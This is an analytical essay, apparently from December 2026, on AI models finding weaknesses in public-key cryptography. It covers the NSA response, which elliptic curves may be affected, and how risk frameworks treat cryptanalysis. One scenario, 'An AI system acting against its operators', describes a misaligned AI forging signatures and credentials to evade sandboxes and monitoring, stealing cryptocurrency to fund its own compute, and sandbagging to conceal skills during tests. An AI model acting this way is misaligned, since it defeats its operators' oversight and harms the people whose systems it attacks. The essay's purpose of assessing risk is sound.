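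They did say that NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, and that the public faces no immediate threat. They also said the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers that Anthropic had published five days earlier. This cleared up some confusion, because when the US government issued a warning on 2 December, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether it referred to those papers.

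How much of the work the models did is unclear. The companies wrote that researchers found the weaknesses while testing models, which could mean that a model worked alone for days or that a specialist used one as an assistant.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has given some confirmation of the discovery, though it learned of it from an NSA briefing. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The centre said the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use and agreed that it posed no immediate threat.

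### Two warnings from Washington

The government's warning of 2 December came in two texts. The NSA issued one of them together with the White House's cyber office and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. The three said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The NSA alone wrote the other, a notice urging everyone who runs or supplies the most sensitive government networks, such as classified and military ones, to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum methods. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA also called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in that notice. Reuters could not immediately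 reconcile the two texts.

The texts differ sharply in tone, but they don't contradict each other. This is an inference, since the agencies have not explained the difference. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be significant if it were widespread but a few years off, or immediate for a handful of systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives a fuller quotation, which shows that the NSA was weighing the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing".

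The urgency also came partly from the needs of military networks and a purchasing deadline. These networks hold information that must stay secret for decades, and the states trying to read it have large computers. Otto notes that new purchases for these networks must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, so the NSA had a reason to press its suppliers that month regardless of what the AI companies had found.

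The companies' wording differs slightly from both. They dropped "widespread" and wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Read literally, this allows for an immediate threat to someone else, such as a government. The drafters may not have intended this distinction, but they consulted officials closely on what to disclose.

### What unnamed sources have added

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that the agency made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with it. Two people then told Reuters that Google had paused as well. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Google's research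 nearly stopped in November and that, according to one of the two people, Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and let the agency see any significant result first.

On 8 December the NSA said that it isn't slowing AI and pushed back on the reports of a requested pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Its denial is compatible with much of what the newspapers described, because an agency could ask three companies to stop one line of research and still truthfully say that it wasn't slowing AI in general. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not denied the reports, and two days earlier he had told a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research.

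A pause would be only weak evidence of danger, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them and would want early, exclusive access to a good attack even if the public had little to fear. If the pause is real, it also makes the companies' silence harder to interpret. Several months without a new attack would ordinarily be mild evidence that the models had already found the easy ones, but since October it may only mean that nobody was looking or that nobody was allowed to publish.

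The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had not broken RSA-2048, the key size common in online finance (summarized in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of much faster progress than expected. It says the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could if they "threw enough compute at it".

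That phrase can mean two things. The companies may already have an attack that cryptographers could check, but that needs more computing power than they have used. Or they may have no such attack, and be forecasting that their models would find one if they searched for longer. Without some indication of how much computing power is "enough", the phrase could apply to a strong cipher as well as a weak one, because unlimited computing power defeats every algorithm described so far.

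### Which algorithms fit

The joint statement narrows the candidates, perhaps more than its authors intended. The steps below are inferences from it, except where a named source reports something directly.

A serious flaw in the standard hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint, would have damaged NIST's post-quantum standards, because SLH-DSA relies entirely on such functions and ML-KEM and ML-DSA use them internally. The companies' first limit therefore makes it unlikely that hash functions are affected. AES is also unlikely to be affected, because the companies and the government both propose post-quantum cryptography as the remedy. Migrating to it would replace the key exchange and the signatures but would not fix a broken AES, which would still encrypt the data.

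The remaining families are those that a quantum computer would also break: factoring, ordinary discrete logarithms and elliptic curves. The report about RSA-2048 is evidence against a major advance in factoring, and so is the NSA's guidance. Matishak and Martin note that the agency suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, could serve as a stopgap. It would be unlikely to suggest this if it knew an efficient way to factor. Both reports are still consistent with a modest speed-up that reduces security by a few bits. A major advance on ordinary discrete logarithms would probably also apply to factoring, and vice versa, because the best attacks on the two problems are closely related.

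Elliptic curves are the remaining candidate, and the New York Times named them on 7 December. *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026) summarizes the newspaper's report, which said that Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI largely replicated it in November. Some sources said that the attack was not merely theoretical and needed no quantum computer, while one said that it seemed to affect only a weaker version of the standard. The newspaper could not determine how severe the weakness was. "Replicated" also does not quite fit the companies' word "separately". If OpenAI's researchers had heard that a weakness existed, that was a valuable hint, and their discovery is poorer evidence that such weaknesses are easy to find.

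"A weaker version" could refer to at least three things.

The mildest possibility is an attack on a curve well under 256 bits, of a kind that new systems no longer use. This would resemble the progress against 1,024-bit RSA.

The phrase could also mean curves with special structure, for which there is some public evidence. On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation warned that the curve BN254 "should now be treated as insecure", including against ordinary computers. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation urged users of the privacy tool Tornado Cash to withdraw their funds, but considers ordinary Ethereum wallets safe. BN254 is a pairing-friendly curve, which means a certain function converts pairs of its points into elements of a finite field, a number system with finitely many members. Privacy tools need this function to check proofs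 quickly, but it also lets attackers move the problem into the field and use methods related to factoring. Zellic's *BN254 security level* reports that advances in those methods had already reduced the curve's security from 128 bits to about 102.

The wallets that the Foundation calls safe use secp256k1, a curve of almost the same length that offers no useful route of this kind. If the Foundation is right about both, BN254's weakness comes from its structure rather than its length. Ethereum's validators also sign with a pairing-friendly curve, and Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, reports that Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, no longer considers their cryptography comfortably safe. But Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether their findings relate to BN254. It would also be odd to describe BN254 as protecting the internet, since it is used mainly in blockchain applications.

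The third possibility is the most serious. P-256, which websites use very widely, is the weaker version of a standard that also includes the longer P-384. Stone reports that on 3 December Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate companies' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027, citing "increased urgency" in the move to post-quantum cryptography. Google named no attack. A quantum computer able to break P-256 would need to be only moderately larger to break P-384, so singling out P-256 fits a worry about an attack by ordinary computers slightly better. It could equally be the first step of a schedule drawn up for other reasons. Bitcoin's secp256k1 has the same length as P-256, and Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, argued that people could no longer treat its security as beyond doubt, though Drake called the accompanying numbers "speculative best guesses".

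Much depends on which of these is right. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second completes about 2^85 steps in a year. An attack would have to remove about 17 of BN254's remaining 102 bits to bring it within that machine's reach, a speed-up of roughly 130,000 times. For P-256, which starts from 128 bits, it would have to remove about 43, a speed-up of nearly nine trillion times. Claude removed a comparable 42 bits from HAWK-512 in July, measured by proven gate counts, but HAWK was four years old, while cryptographers have studied elliptic curves since 1985.

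### The companies' own deadline

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to complete their own migration several years from now, but in the joint statement they moved the deadline to mid-2027, and earlier for critical systems. This change is stronger evidence than their words, because they are spending money and using engineering time on it, and they are among the few who know the details. It suggests that both consider an attack on today's public-key cryptography possible within a few years, and likely enough to justify the expense.

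The deadline does not prove that the two companies already have such an attack. Both know how fast their models are improving, and may be preparing for what the next ones will find. They also pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If so, a Chinese laboratory could repeat an October discovery by about January, months before either company has finished. The companies had also just joined the government in urging everyone else to hurry, so a slow schedule of their own would have been hard to justify.

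The date also suggests an upper limit on how practical the attack is. A company that knew how to break the keys in its own servers with little computing power would not wait up to seven months. As a stopgap, it could change to a longer curve or a larger RSA key within days or weeks. The slower timetable fits an attack that still needs too much computing power, or one that works only on curves the companies don't depend on. Presumably neither company knows of a practical attack on ML-KEM, since both are moving to the new standards even though Anthropic has said publicly that it has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

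### Where the findings fall on the scale of breaks

The evidence supports a range of grades on the five-grade scale. The lowest is a theoretical attack on a widely used curve that removes some bits of security but leaves far too much work for anyone to carry out. A purely asymptotic result would fit poorly, because the agencies said that the discoveries affect systems currently in use. The highest is a practical attack on deployed parameters, though only for a weaker curve. That would agree with the sources who told the Times that the attack was not merely theoretical and, if few people rely on the curve, with the companies' assurance to the public.

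A practical attack on P-256 itself is outside this range but not impossible. If one exists, the companies' assurance is misleading and their timetable is reckless. The assurance deserves some trust because it is specific and signed, and because later disclosure could show it to be false. The anonymous reports deserve less trust, especially where they disagree about whether an attack exists.

The companies could narrow the range considerably without explaining their method. Naming the affected curve would show whether the problem affects a few blockchain tools or most websites. An estimate of the remaining bits of security for P-256, secp256k1 and X25519 would show users how much margin is left. The companies should also state whether an attacker must repeat the full work for each key.

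A demonstration would be even more convincing. An independent cryptographer could generate a random public key on a curve of an agreed length and challenge the companies to find the private key. A correct answer would prove that they can break that curve. Repeating the test with longer curves would show roughly the longest curve they can break, without directly revealing how the attack works.

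## What would make code-breaking by AI a serious risk

An AI capability does serious harm only through a risk pathway, a chain of steps from what the system can do to the damage. Someone has to obtain the capability, have a reason to use it, and get further with it than they could have otherwise. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company watches a capability most closely if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

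Code-breaking needs a slightly different set of tests: likelihood, harm, uplift, warning and repair. This set omits measurability, which matters for designing evaluations but doesn't affect how dangerous a break is. It adds warning because engineers can replace an algorithm if they learn early enough that it is failing.

### Five tests

The likelihood of harm depends on whether AI finds a break and whether the attacker in question gets hold of it. Cryptographers disagree about how likely a break is. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that OpenAI's October release of more than 300 mathematical results worried some of the most prominent cryptographers.

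OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A government that read everyone's messages might never reach that threshold, so the loss of privacy and political freedom has to count separately.

Uplift is what a capability lets an attacker do that they could not already do by other means, and it depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of an earlier year, such as 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares it with a world without generative AI. Those baselines suit a company that wants to know what its models add, but they exaggerate the danger of code-breaking, because AI can now also find and exploit software flaws. An attacker who can do both gains from code-breaking only what hacking would not have delivered. The fairer baseline is everything else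 the same attacker can do today, including with AI.

Warning is the time between the first public sign of a break and its first harmful use. Blockworks' *Can blockchains save the internet?* contrasts AI with quantum computers, which depend on hardware that improves slowly and in public, whereas a mathematical insight could arrive suddenly. Past breaks only partly support this. SIKE was broken suddenly, but twelve years passed between the theoretical attack on SHA-1 and the first real collision.

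Repair is how much of the damage people can undo. A bank can refund a customer and a company can issue new keys, but nobody can make a message secret again once an adversary has read it. Even where a remedy exists, the Internet Society's *Not the Encryption Apocalypse…Yet* predicts that many places would stay vulnerable for a long time because people cannot upgrade their systems or don't know how.

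A capability can be likely and still fail the test of uplift. Suppose a small firm runs a mail server that has a 1,024-bit RSA key and that nobody has updated for fifteen years. A criminal with enough rented graphics processors can factor that key now or will be able to soon, so the likelihood is high. But the server almost certainly has known software flaws, so the criminal can get into the same mailbox with an ordinary hacking tool and gains nothing by factoring the key. Factoring would help an intelligence agency a great deal if it had recorded the server's traffic ten years ago and the firm had since deleted the emails, because no intrusion could recover them. Older versions of TLS often let a machine encrypt the shared secret directly with the server's RSA key, so factoring that one key would open every recorded session that used this method.

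### Four scenarios

Uplift therefore depends on who the attacker is and what they want. In the scenarios below, the criminals have a thousand rented processors that each perform 10^10 steps a second, and the state has a machine that performs 10^18.

| Scenario | What must fail | Computing power available | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a public model | Signatures or key exchange at sizes in use, above all the curve behind cryptocurrency wallets | About 2^64 steps a month | Victims, as soon as money is missing |
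| A state or company keeps a break secret | Key exchange, or the RSA keys that protected old recordings | About 2^85 steps a year | Probably nobody outside |
| An AI system acts against its operators | Signatures | Whatever it can divert, hijack or buy | The operators, if their monitoring works |
| Public-key encryption stops being possible | Every problem with a usable trapdoor | Little, or longer keys would restore security | Everyone, once someone publishes the attacks |

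### Criminals with a public model

The cost of finding an attack is separate from the cost of running it. Finding the attack on HAWK took roughly $100,000 of computing, which an organized gang could pay. Once an attack exists as a program, people can use it without understanding the mathematics. Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that attacks that recover keys within hours are extremely easy to verify, since their discoverers can share the code for anyone to try. Criminals who bought such a program from each other could check it just as easily.

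Running the attack is the greater obstacle. To break a P-256 key in a month, the criminals would need an attack that removed about 64 of its 128 bits of security, while the state could break one in a year with an attack that removed 43. The criminals' attack would therefore have to use about a million times less computation. They would also probably get the model after its developer had tested it. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly to give defenders time. That protection is weaker for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them.

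Code-breaking by AI would help little with most crimes. A gang that wants to defraud a bank's customers can already imitate the bank by email or telephone. If the gang could compute the bank's private key, its imitation would be much better, because it could present the bank's genuine certificate, and nothing unusual would appear in the public logs that browser makers check for suspicious certificates. But the gang would still have to intercept the customers' connections, and the bank could reverse many of the payments.

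Cryptocurrency is the exception. Careful owners keep their private keys on devices that never touch the internet, so a thief has nothing to hack. A thief who could compute a private key from a public one would not need the device. Bitcoin hides many public keys behind a hash until the owner first spends from an address, so some wallets would be safe for a while. The Rupture Brief puts the price of a bitcoin on 5 December between $43,300 and $44,700, so the roughly 20 million in existence are worth close to $900 billion. Thieves could turn only a fraction of that into cash, since everyone would see the thefts on the public ledger and the price would collapse. But no bank could reverse the thefts, and the holders' losses could pass OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

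### A break that its owner keeps secret

A government can use attacks that no criminal could afford. The Internet Society thinks that states with supercomputers can probably already factor RSA keys about 340 digits long, or roughly 1,130 bits. It estimates that this would require billions of dollars up front and then a couple of hours per key, so one installation could break about 4,000 keys a year. That is far too slow to read everybody's traffic, since modern connections normally use a fresh secret each time, but 4,000 well-chosen conversations would be very valuable to an intelligence agency.

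Code-breaking by AI helps an attacker most against the best-defended targets and old recordings of encrypted messages, where hacking helps least. Outsiders would get almost no warning that a code had been broken. Britain, for example, kept its wartime breaking of Enigma from the public until the 1970s. Outsiders might notice only indirect signs, such as an unexplained rush to retire one elliptic curve. Switching to new encryption would protect later messages but not the ones already recorded.

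The harm is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. Espionage seldom kills thousands of people by itself, though it could if a state read its enemy's orders during a war. A state could also arrest dissidents after reading their messages, without revealing how it found them.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 already resemble this scenario. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies have restricted access to the research. The Rupture Brief says that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming "the private holding" of two laboratories and the officials they consult. But the companies and the government announced that the weaknesses exist and urged everyone to migrate, which an agency hoping to exploit them for years would have avoided.

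Secrecy also creates a risk of theft or leaks. A program that recovers keys might be small enough to email, so an intruder or a departing employee could give it to another state, which would then have to pay only to run it, not to repeat the research.

### An AI system acting against its operators

An AI system that turned against the people running it would gain most from forging signatures. If it computed a software vendor's private key, it could sign a malicious update, and every device that installs the vendor's updates automatically would accept it.

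The system would still have to deliver the file. It could break into the vendor's update server, or take over a network that the devices use and impersonate the server there. But a system that can break into the vendor may also be able to steal the signing key, or add its own code to the product before the vendor signs it. Human intruders added code this way at the software company SolarWinds in 2020, without any cryptanalysis. For software updates, code-breaking therefore adds little to strong hacking skills.

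Code-breaking adds more to the risk if the AI system needs money. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects future agents to seek independence from human control and to "pay their own bills for the compute they run on", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. His example is agents that sell services to people. An agent that could break codes to steal cryptocurrency could pay those bills without relying on customers or banks, who could cut it off.

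Cryptography also protects the operators' own controls, including the logins and permissions that determine what a model can reach. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. One way a model could get past them is by forging credentials, and the indirect harm could be much larger than the harm from any theft.

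A system in this position, like a criminal, needs an attack that takes little computing power, because it has to divert, hijack or buy that power. Diverting its operators' own machines is risky, since a key search lasting weeks ought to stand out to anyone monitoring them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that covers all use of its Astra model with tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

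Testing provides a less dependable early warning in this scenario than in the others. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in evaluations than under real conditions, as an area that needs more research. If a model concealed its skill at cryptanalysis during testing, its developer would release it or give it more internal access without knowing that a break was possible.

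### Life without public-key encryption

Public-key encryption between strangers would become impossible only if someone found fast attacks on all five families of problems behind it, and on any replacement. The attacks would have to stay fast as keys grow, since engineers could otherwise lengthen the keys. In the AI Frontiers essay on the end of encryption, Pimpale calls the result Minicrypt, Impagliazzo's name for a world with symmetric ciphers but no public-key encryption. Minicrypt still has one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The present world looks like what Impagliazzo called Cryptomania, which also has public-key encryption.

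Pimpale adds that the same thing could happen in practice without any general breakthrough. If new attacks broke individual schemes faster than engineers could replace them, nobody could rely on public-key encryption, even if a secure scheme existed somewhere.

Symmetric ciphers, hash functions and digital signatures would survive, because they need only one-way functions. People could still sign code, update their devices securely and own cryptocurrency, and Pimpale expects most software to work as it does today. But vendors and blockchains would first have to move to signatures built from hash functions, such as SLH-DSA, because the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most of them use now would fail along with public-key encryption.

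In Minicrypt, strangers would have to meet before they could use end-to-end encryption, perhaps so that one could scan a QR code on the other's phone. At present, two users of the messaging app Signal can build a shared key from each other's public keys without meeting, so the company cannot read their messages. To be certain that Signal passed on the right keys, they have to compare a short code.

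People who cannot meet would still have a weak substitute. Ralph Merkle showed in the 1970s how two strangers can use one-way functions to make an eavesdropper's work roughly the square of their own. If each stranger performed 2^30 steps, the eavesdropper would need about 2^60. The strangers would have to exchange gigabytes of data, and the state's machine would still finish in about a second.

Nobody can visit every website's owner in person, so the web would need trusted intermediaries. Each user and each website would share a secret key with an intermediary. When the user opened a page, the intermediary would create a new key and send each side a copy, encrypted with the secret key it shared with that side. Kerberos, a system long used in company networks, works in much the same way. Browsers could keep the padlock symbol, and most people would notice little difference once they were online.

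Getting online would change more, because the user's first secret has to arrive by a channel that is already secure, which Pimpale thinks would mean delivering it physically. SIM cards already do this, since each holds a secret shared with the mobile carrier. A new customer would need an account with an intermediary as well as one with an internet provider.

That arrangement would invite surveillance. An intermediary that creates every key can read every conversation and forge messages from either side. Because everyone would need an account, a government could use the intermediaries to check ages and identities or to cut people off. Pimpale compares this with the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in the 1990s for encrypting telephone calls. Officials would have held the keys and could have used them under a court order. Few people adopted the chip, and freely available public-key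 software gave people an alternative that would not exist in Minicrypt.

Pimpale's remedy is to divide the intermediary's role among several providers in different countries, so that, for instance, any three of five must cooperate to produce a key. One way to do this uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. The user's device picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret key, then sends one point on it through each of the five providers. The website can reconstruct the parabola, and so the key, from any three points. One provider alone, or two that compare their points, would learn nothing about the key, provided that the arithmetic uses remainders as Diffie–Hellman does. No single government's court order could then expose a conversation. The protection is still weaker than today's, since three providers acting together could read everything.

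Pimpale recommends building this infrastructure now, while there is time to design it with privacy in mind. But governments might push people onto it even if public-key encryption survives. Engineers could reduce that danger by mixing the intermediaries' key with one from an ordinary public-key exchange. An eavesdropper would then have to both corrupt the intermediaries and break the public-key exchange.

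Governments would benefit most in this scenario, because they would gain routine access to conversations that they can now read only by hacking individual devices. The public would probably have some warning if the families of problems were broken one at a time and the discoverers published their results. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), even thinks that "this could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world is still choosing and adopting its next algorithms. Green makes an exception for the case in which all the hard problems are broken. HAWK supports Green's optimism, since its designers withdrew it before anyone depended on it. But ML-KEM already protects most browser traffic to Cloudflare, so a serious attack on it would come too late to replace it before people depended on it.

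### How current risk frameworks treat cryptanalysis

None of the main frameworks gives code-breaking its own threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if, among other things, it automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A practical flaw in P-256 would fit that description, so the framework implicitly covers cryptanalysis under cybersecurity.

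The higher level, "Critical", fits code-breaking less well because it concerns models that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plan and carry out whole attacks of a new kind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced the first model at this level in September 2026, likewise refers to finding security flaws and exploiting them without a person guiding each step. A model could qualify with no skill at cryptanalysis, while one that halved the bits of security of an elliptic curve might not qualify if it never turned the result into an attack on a real system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, has a risk tier for "cyber offense" but none for cryptanalysis. The company said in August that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to reflect what future models can do.

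Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) omits cryptanalysis. The version that took effect on 8 July, less than three weeks before the company published the attack on HAWK, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Code-breaking could come under automated research, which covers fields where rapid progress might threaten international security. However, the policy's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI, and for now the company's evaluations for this threshold cover only AI research. Anthropic therefore tests its models' cryptographic abilities, but this policy sets no level at which the results would require extra safeguards.

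Google's framework, which also applies to Google DeepMind, has a single threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The definition doesn't mention cryptanalysis but is broad enough to include it. Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a model at this level, partly because automated defenses could offset the damage if someone stole it. That reasoning makes sense for software bugs, which AI can help to patch, but it fits cryptanalysis less well because a patch can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

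The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, has a section on cyberattacks but none on cryptanalysis. It appeared in February, five months before the results on HAWK and AES.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) classifies the July results as a hazard, meaning that they could plausibly lead to harm. That label is defensible, but the explanation is confused. The entry argues that the findings point to a credible risk of quantum computers and AI together breaking Bitcoin's cryptography, but Bitcoin does not use HAWK, and the attack on HAWK does not need a quantum computer.

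A threshold for cryptanalysis would be easier to test than most of those in the frameworks. Evaluators could give a model public keys of increasing length and see which private keys it recovered. The test would be reliable, but its warning would come late, since a model that could recover keys of the lengths in use would already be dangerous. Partial advances, such as the one on seven-round AES, would come earlier but are much harder to assess. Green notes that even a computer-checked proof of such a speed-up depends on the wording of the theorem, which a human expert often has to judge.

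## Why many cryptographers doubt that AI will break encryption

The risk frameworks may overlook cryptanalysis partly because many cryptographers have expected little of AI in this field, and some still do. Three days after Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, Aumasson (2026) predicted in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that large language models "won't break any of the established cryptographic schemes".

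People often conflate two doubts, that AI can find serious breaks and that a break would matter much when attackers have easier ways in. Bruce Schneier, who wrote the standard cryptography textbook of the 1990s, has argued the second since 2000. Schneier's *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* repeats a line from 2016, "math has no agency; it can't actually secure anything". The math has to run as software on machines that people configure and use, and most failures happen there. That argument would hold even if AI turned out to be brilliant at cryptanalysis. The doubt about what AI can find rests on five premises, some much stronger than others.

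### Decades of failed attacks

RSA dates from 1977 and elliptic-curve cryptography from 1985, and AES has been a US standard since 2001. Aumasson says established symmetric designs have received thousands of hours of scrutiny, most of it unpublished because it was unsuccessful. Anthropic and OpenAI accept this reasoning, writing jointly that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

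How much trust a cipher deserves depends on who has tried to break it and for how long. A full-time researcher works about 2,000 hours a year, so 10,000 hours is five people working for one year. The true total for AES must be far higher, especially if the secret work of intelligence agencies is included. But Matthew Green thinks too few people have worked on the problems underlying public-key cryptography, even old ones such as RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attack remains. The weaknesses announced in December support his view, since public researchers had missed them. If the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, as the press reported, those researchers had missed them for about forty years.

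NIST's first post-quantum contest provides a rough count of how often cryptographers misjudge new schemes. Bernstein (2023) followed all 69 submissions from 2017 to November 2023 in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*. He counted a scheme as broken if its smallest proposed version had turned out to be easier to attack than AES-128, the contest's minimum security level, and counted unclear cases as unbroken.

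| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Those still unbroken when the first round ended | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Those that NIST picked for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Researchers demonstrated 20 of the 33 breaks, so most were more than disputes over a few bits of security. The schemes NIST kept also failed more often than the pool it chose from. It kept ten of the twelve schemes that were later broken, but only half of the other 36. Random selection would do this badly less than one time in a hundred if the schemes failed independently, but four of the ten used the same kind of error-correcting code and were broken together. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have given speed too much weight, or that its choices attracted more attackers. He had competing designs in the contest, though the count treats unclear cases as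 unbroken, which favors the schemes.

Some schemes were broken very late. Rainbow, a signature scheme, lasted until 2022, when Ward Beullens showed how to recover a key in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, whose basic design had been public since 2011, was broken a few months later, just weeks after NIST had moved it into the fourth round. Its security depended on a hidden path between two elliptic curves. Finding such a path still looks hard in general, but SIKE's users also had to publish where the path sent certain points so that both sides could arrive at the same key. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru realized that they could recover the path by combining these extra points with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. An improved version of their program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about ten minutes on a single processor core, and others then broke the largest in 11 seconds.

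Bernstein's figures also show that schemes that survived the first round were broken less often afterward. During that round, which lasted about 13 months, schemes were broken at a rate of roughly 28% a year. The rate for the survivors was then roughly 6% a year. A scheme that has lasted forty years should be safer still. But even at 6% a year, a quarter of schemes would be broken in less than five years, and some of the data that new schemes now protect has to stay secret for decades.

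A scheme can also weaken without being broken. Bernstein's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, describes a 2010 proposal to use lattices of dimension 256, which were supposed to take at least 2^150 operations to break. Many later papers each removed a few bits of security, and designers moved to much larger dimensions as a result. Two more attack speed-ups appeared in October and December 2025. In February 2026, another paper reported exploiting ML-KEM's algebraic structure to reduce its security by a few bits.

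ML-KEM's designers chose higher-rank lattices, built from several blocks, because attacks on single-block lattices were improving. In June Bernstein asked whether attacks would remain limited to single-block lattices. Five months later Anthropic's quantum algorithm worked against lattices with several blocks too, although only asymptotically.

A long record of withstanding attack is good evidence that AES is secure, fair evidence for RSA and elliptic curves, and weak evidence for structured lattices. That record reflects only human effort, so it is weaker evidence of what a much larger effort would find.

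### Disorder and spare rounds

Green compares designing a symmetric cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and then burying it in cement. The mess is deliberate. Aumasson, who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, describes it as a long sequence of additions, bit rotations and XORs. (XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ.)

That mixture is awkward to analyze. With XOR, flipping the last bit of one input always flips only the last bit of the output, but with addition the effect depends on the numbers. In four-bit arithmetic, 0110 + 0001 is 0111, and flipping the last bit of the second number changes the sum to 0110, which differs in one bit. But 0111 + 0001 is 1000, and the same flip changes the sum to 0111, which differs in all four. Rotation then moves the changed bits to new positions, where the next addition spreads them further. After enough rounds,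 Aumasson says, there is no simpler way to describe the result than to list the steps.

In differential cryptanalysis, attackers look for differences that get through this process more often than they should. Aumasson regards most attacks on symmetric ciphers as forms of this method. If the best pattern of differences survives each round one time in 64, or 2^6, it survives ten rounds one time in 2^60, so the attacker needs about 2^60 samples. It survives twenty rounds one time in 2^120. Doubling the rounds therefore squares the attacker's work while halving the cipher's speed. In *Another New AES Attack*, Schneier gives the designer's rule of thumb, which is to use two or three times as many rounds as anyone can break.

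Strengthening a public-key scheme takes more extra computation than strengthening a symmetric cipher. To go from 128 to 256 bits of security, AES needs fourteen rounds instead of ten, while RSA needs a key of 15,360 bits instead of 3,072, which makes decryption roughly a hundred times slower.

Aumasson overstates the case when he writes that symmetric ciphers have "no mathematical structure". The substitution table in AES has a neat algebraic structure, which both Claude and a human team exploited in July. Aumasson mentions other exceptions, including Poseidon, a hash function designed to be algebraically simple so that proof systems could handle it quickly.

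Ciphers that few people have examined are also at risk, because their designs may contain flaws that undermine the disorder meant to protect them. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, reprints the abstract of CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks drawn mainly from four NIST competitions. Each of the five models tested broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes that had no known practical break. One new attack recovers keys from SpoC, a symmetric design for small devices, through a flaw that apparently nobody had noticed.

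Designers choose how many spare rounds to include, and they are tempted to cut them for speed. In *Too Much Crypto* (2019), Aumasson argued that many ciphers have more rounds than they need, and BLAKE3 has seven where its predecessor BLAKE2s had ten. Aumasson is confident that AI won't refute that paper's conjectures. But extra rounds take little computation, and a designer who is less sure about AI would keep them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) recommends choosing parameters that can withstand attacks improved by AI.

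Even with these exceptions, the argument from disorder holds up best of the five. Claude's long search for attacks on AES found none that reached the full ten rounds. Aumasson thinks this failure may be more significant than the attack Claude did find. If a model ever broke the ten-round version, engineers could switch to the fourteen-round one, which most software already supports, and only traffic already recorded would remain exposed. None of this helps with key exchange, which needs a trapdoor and therefore structure.

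### No pattern to learn

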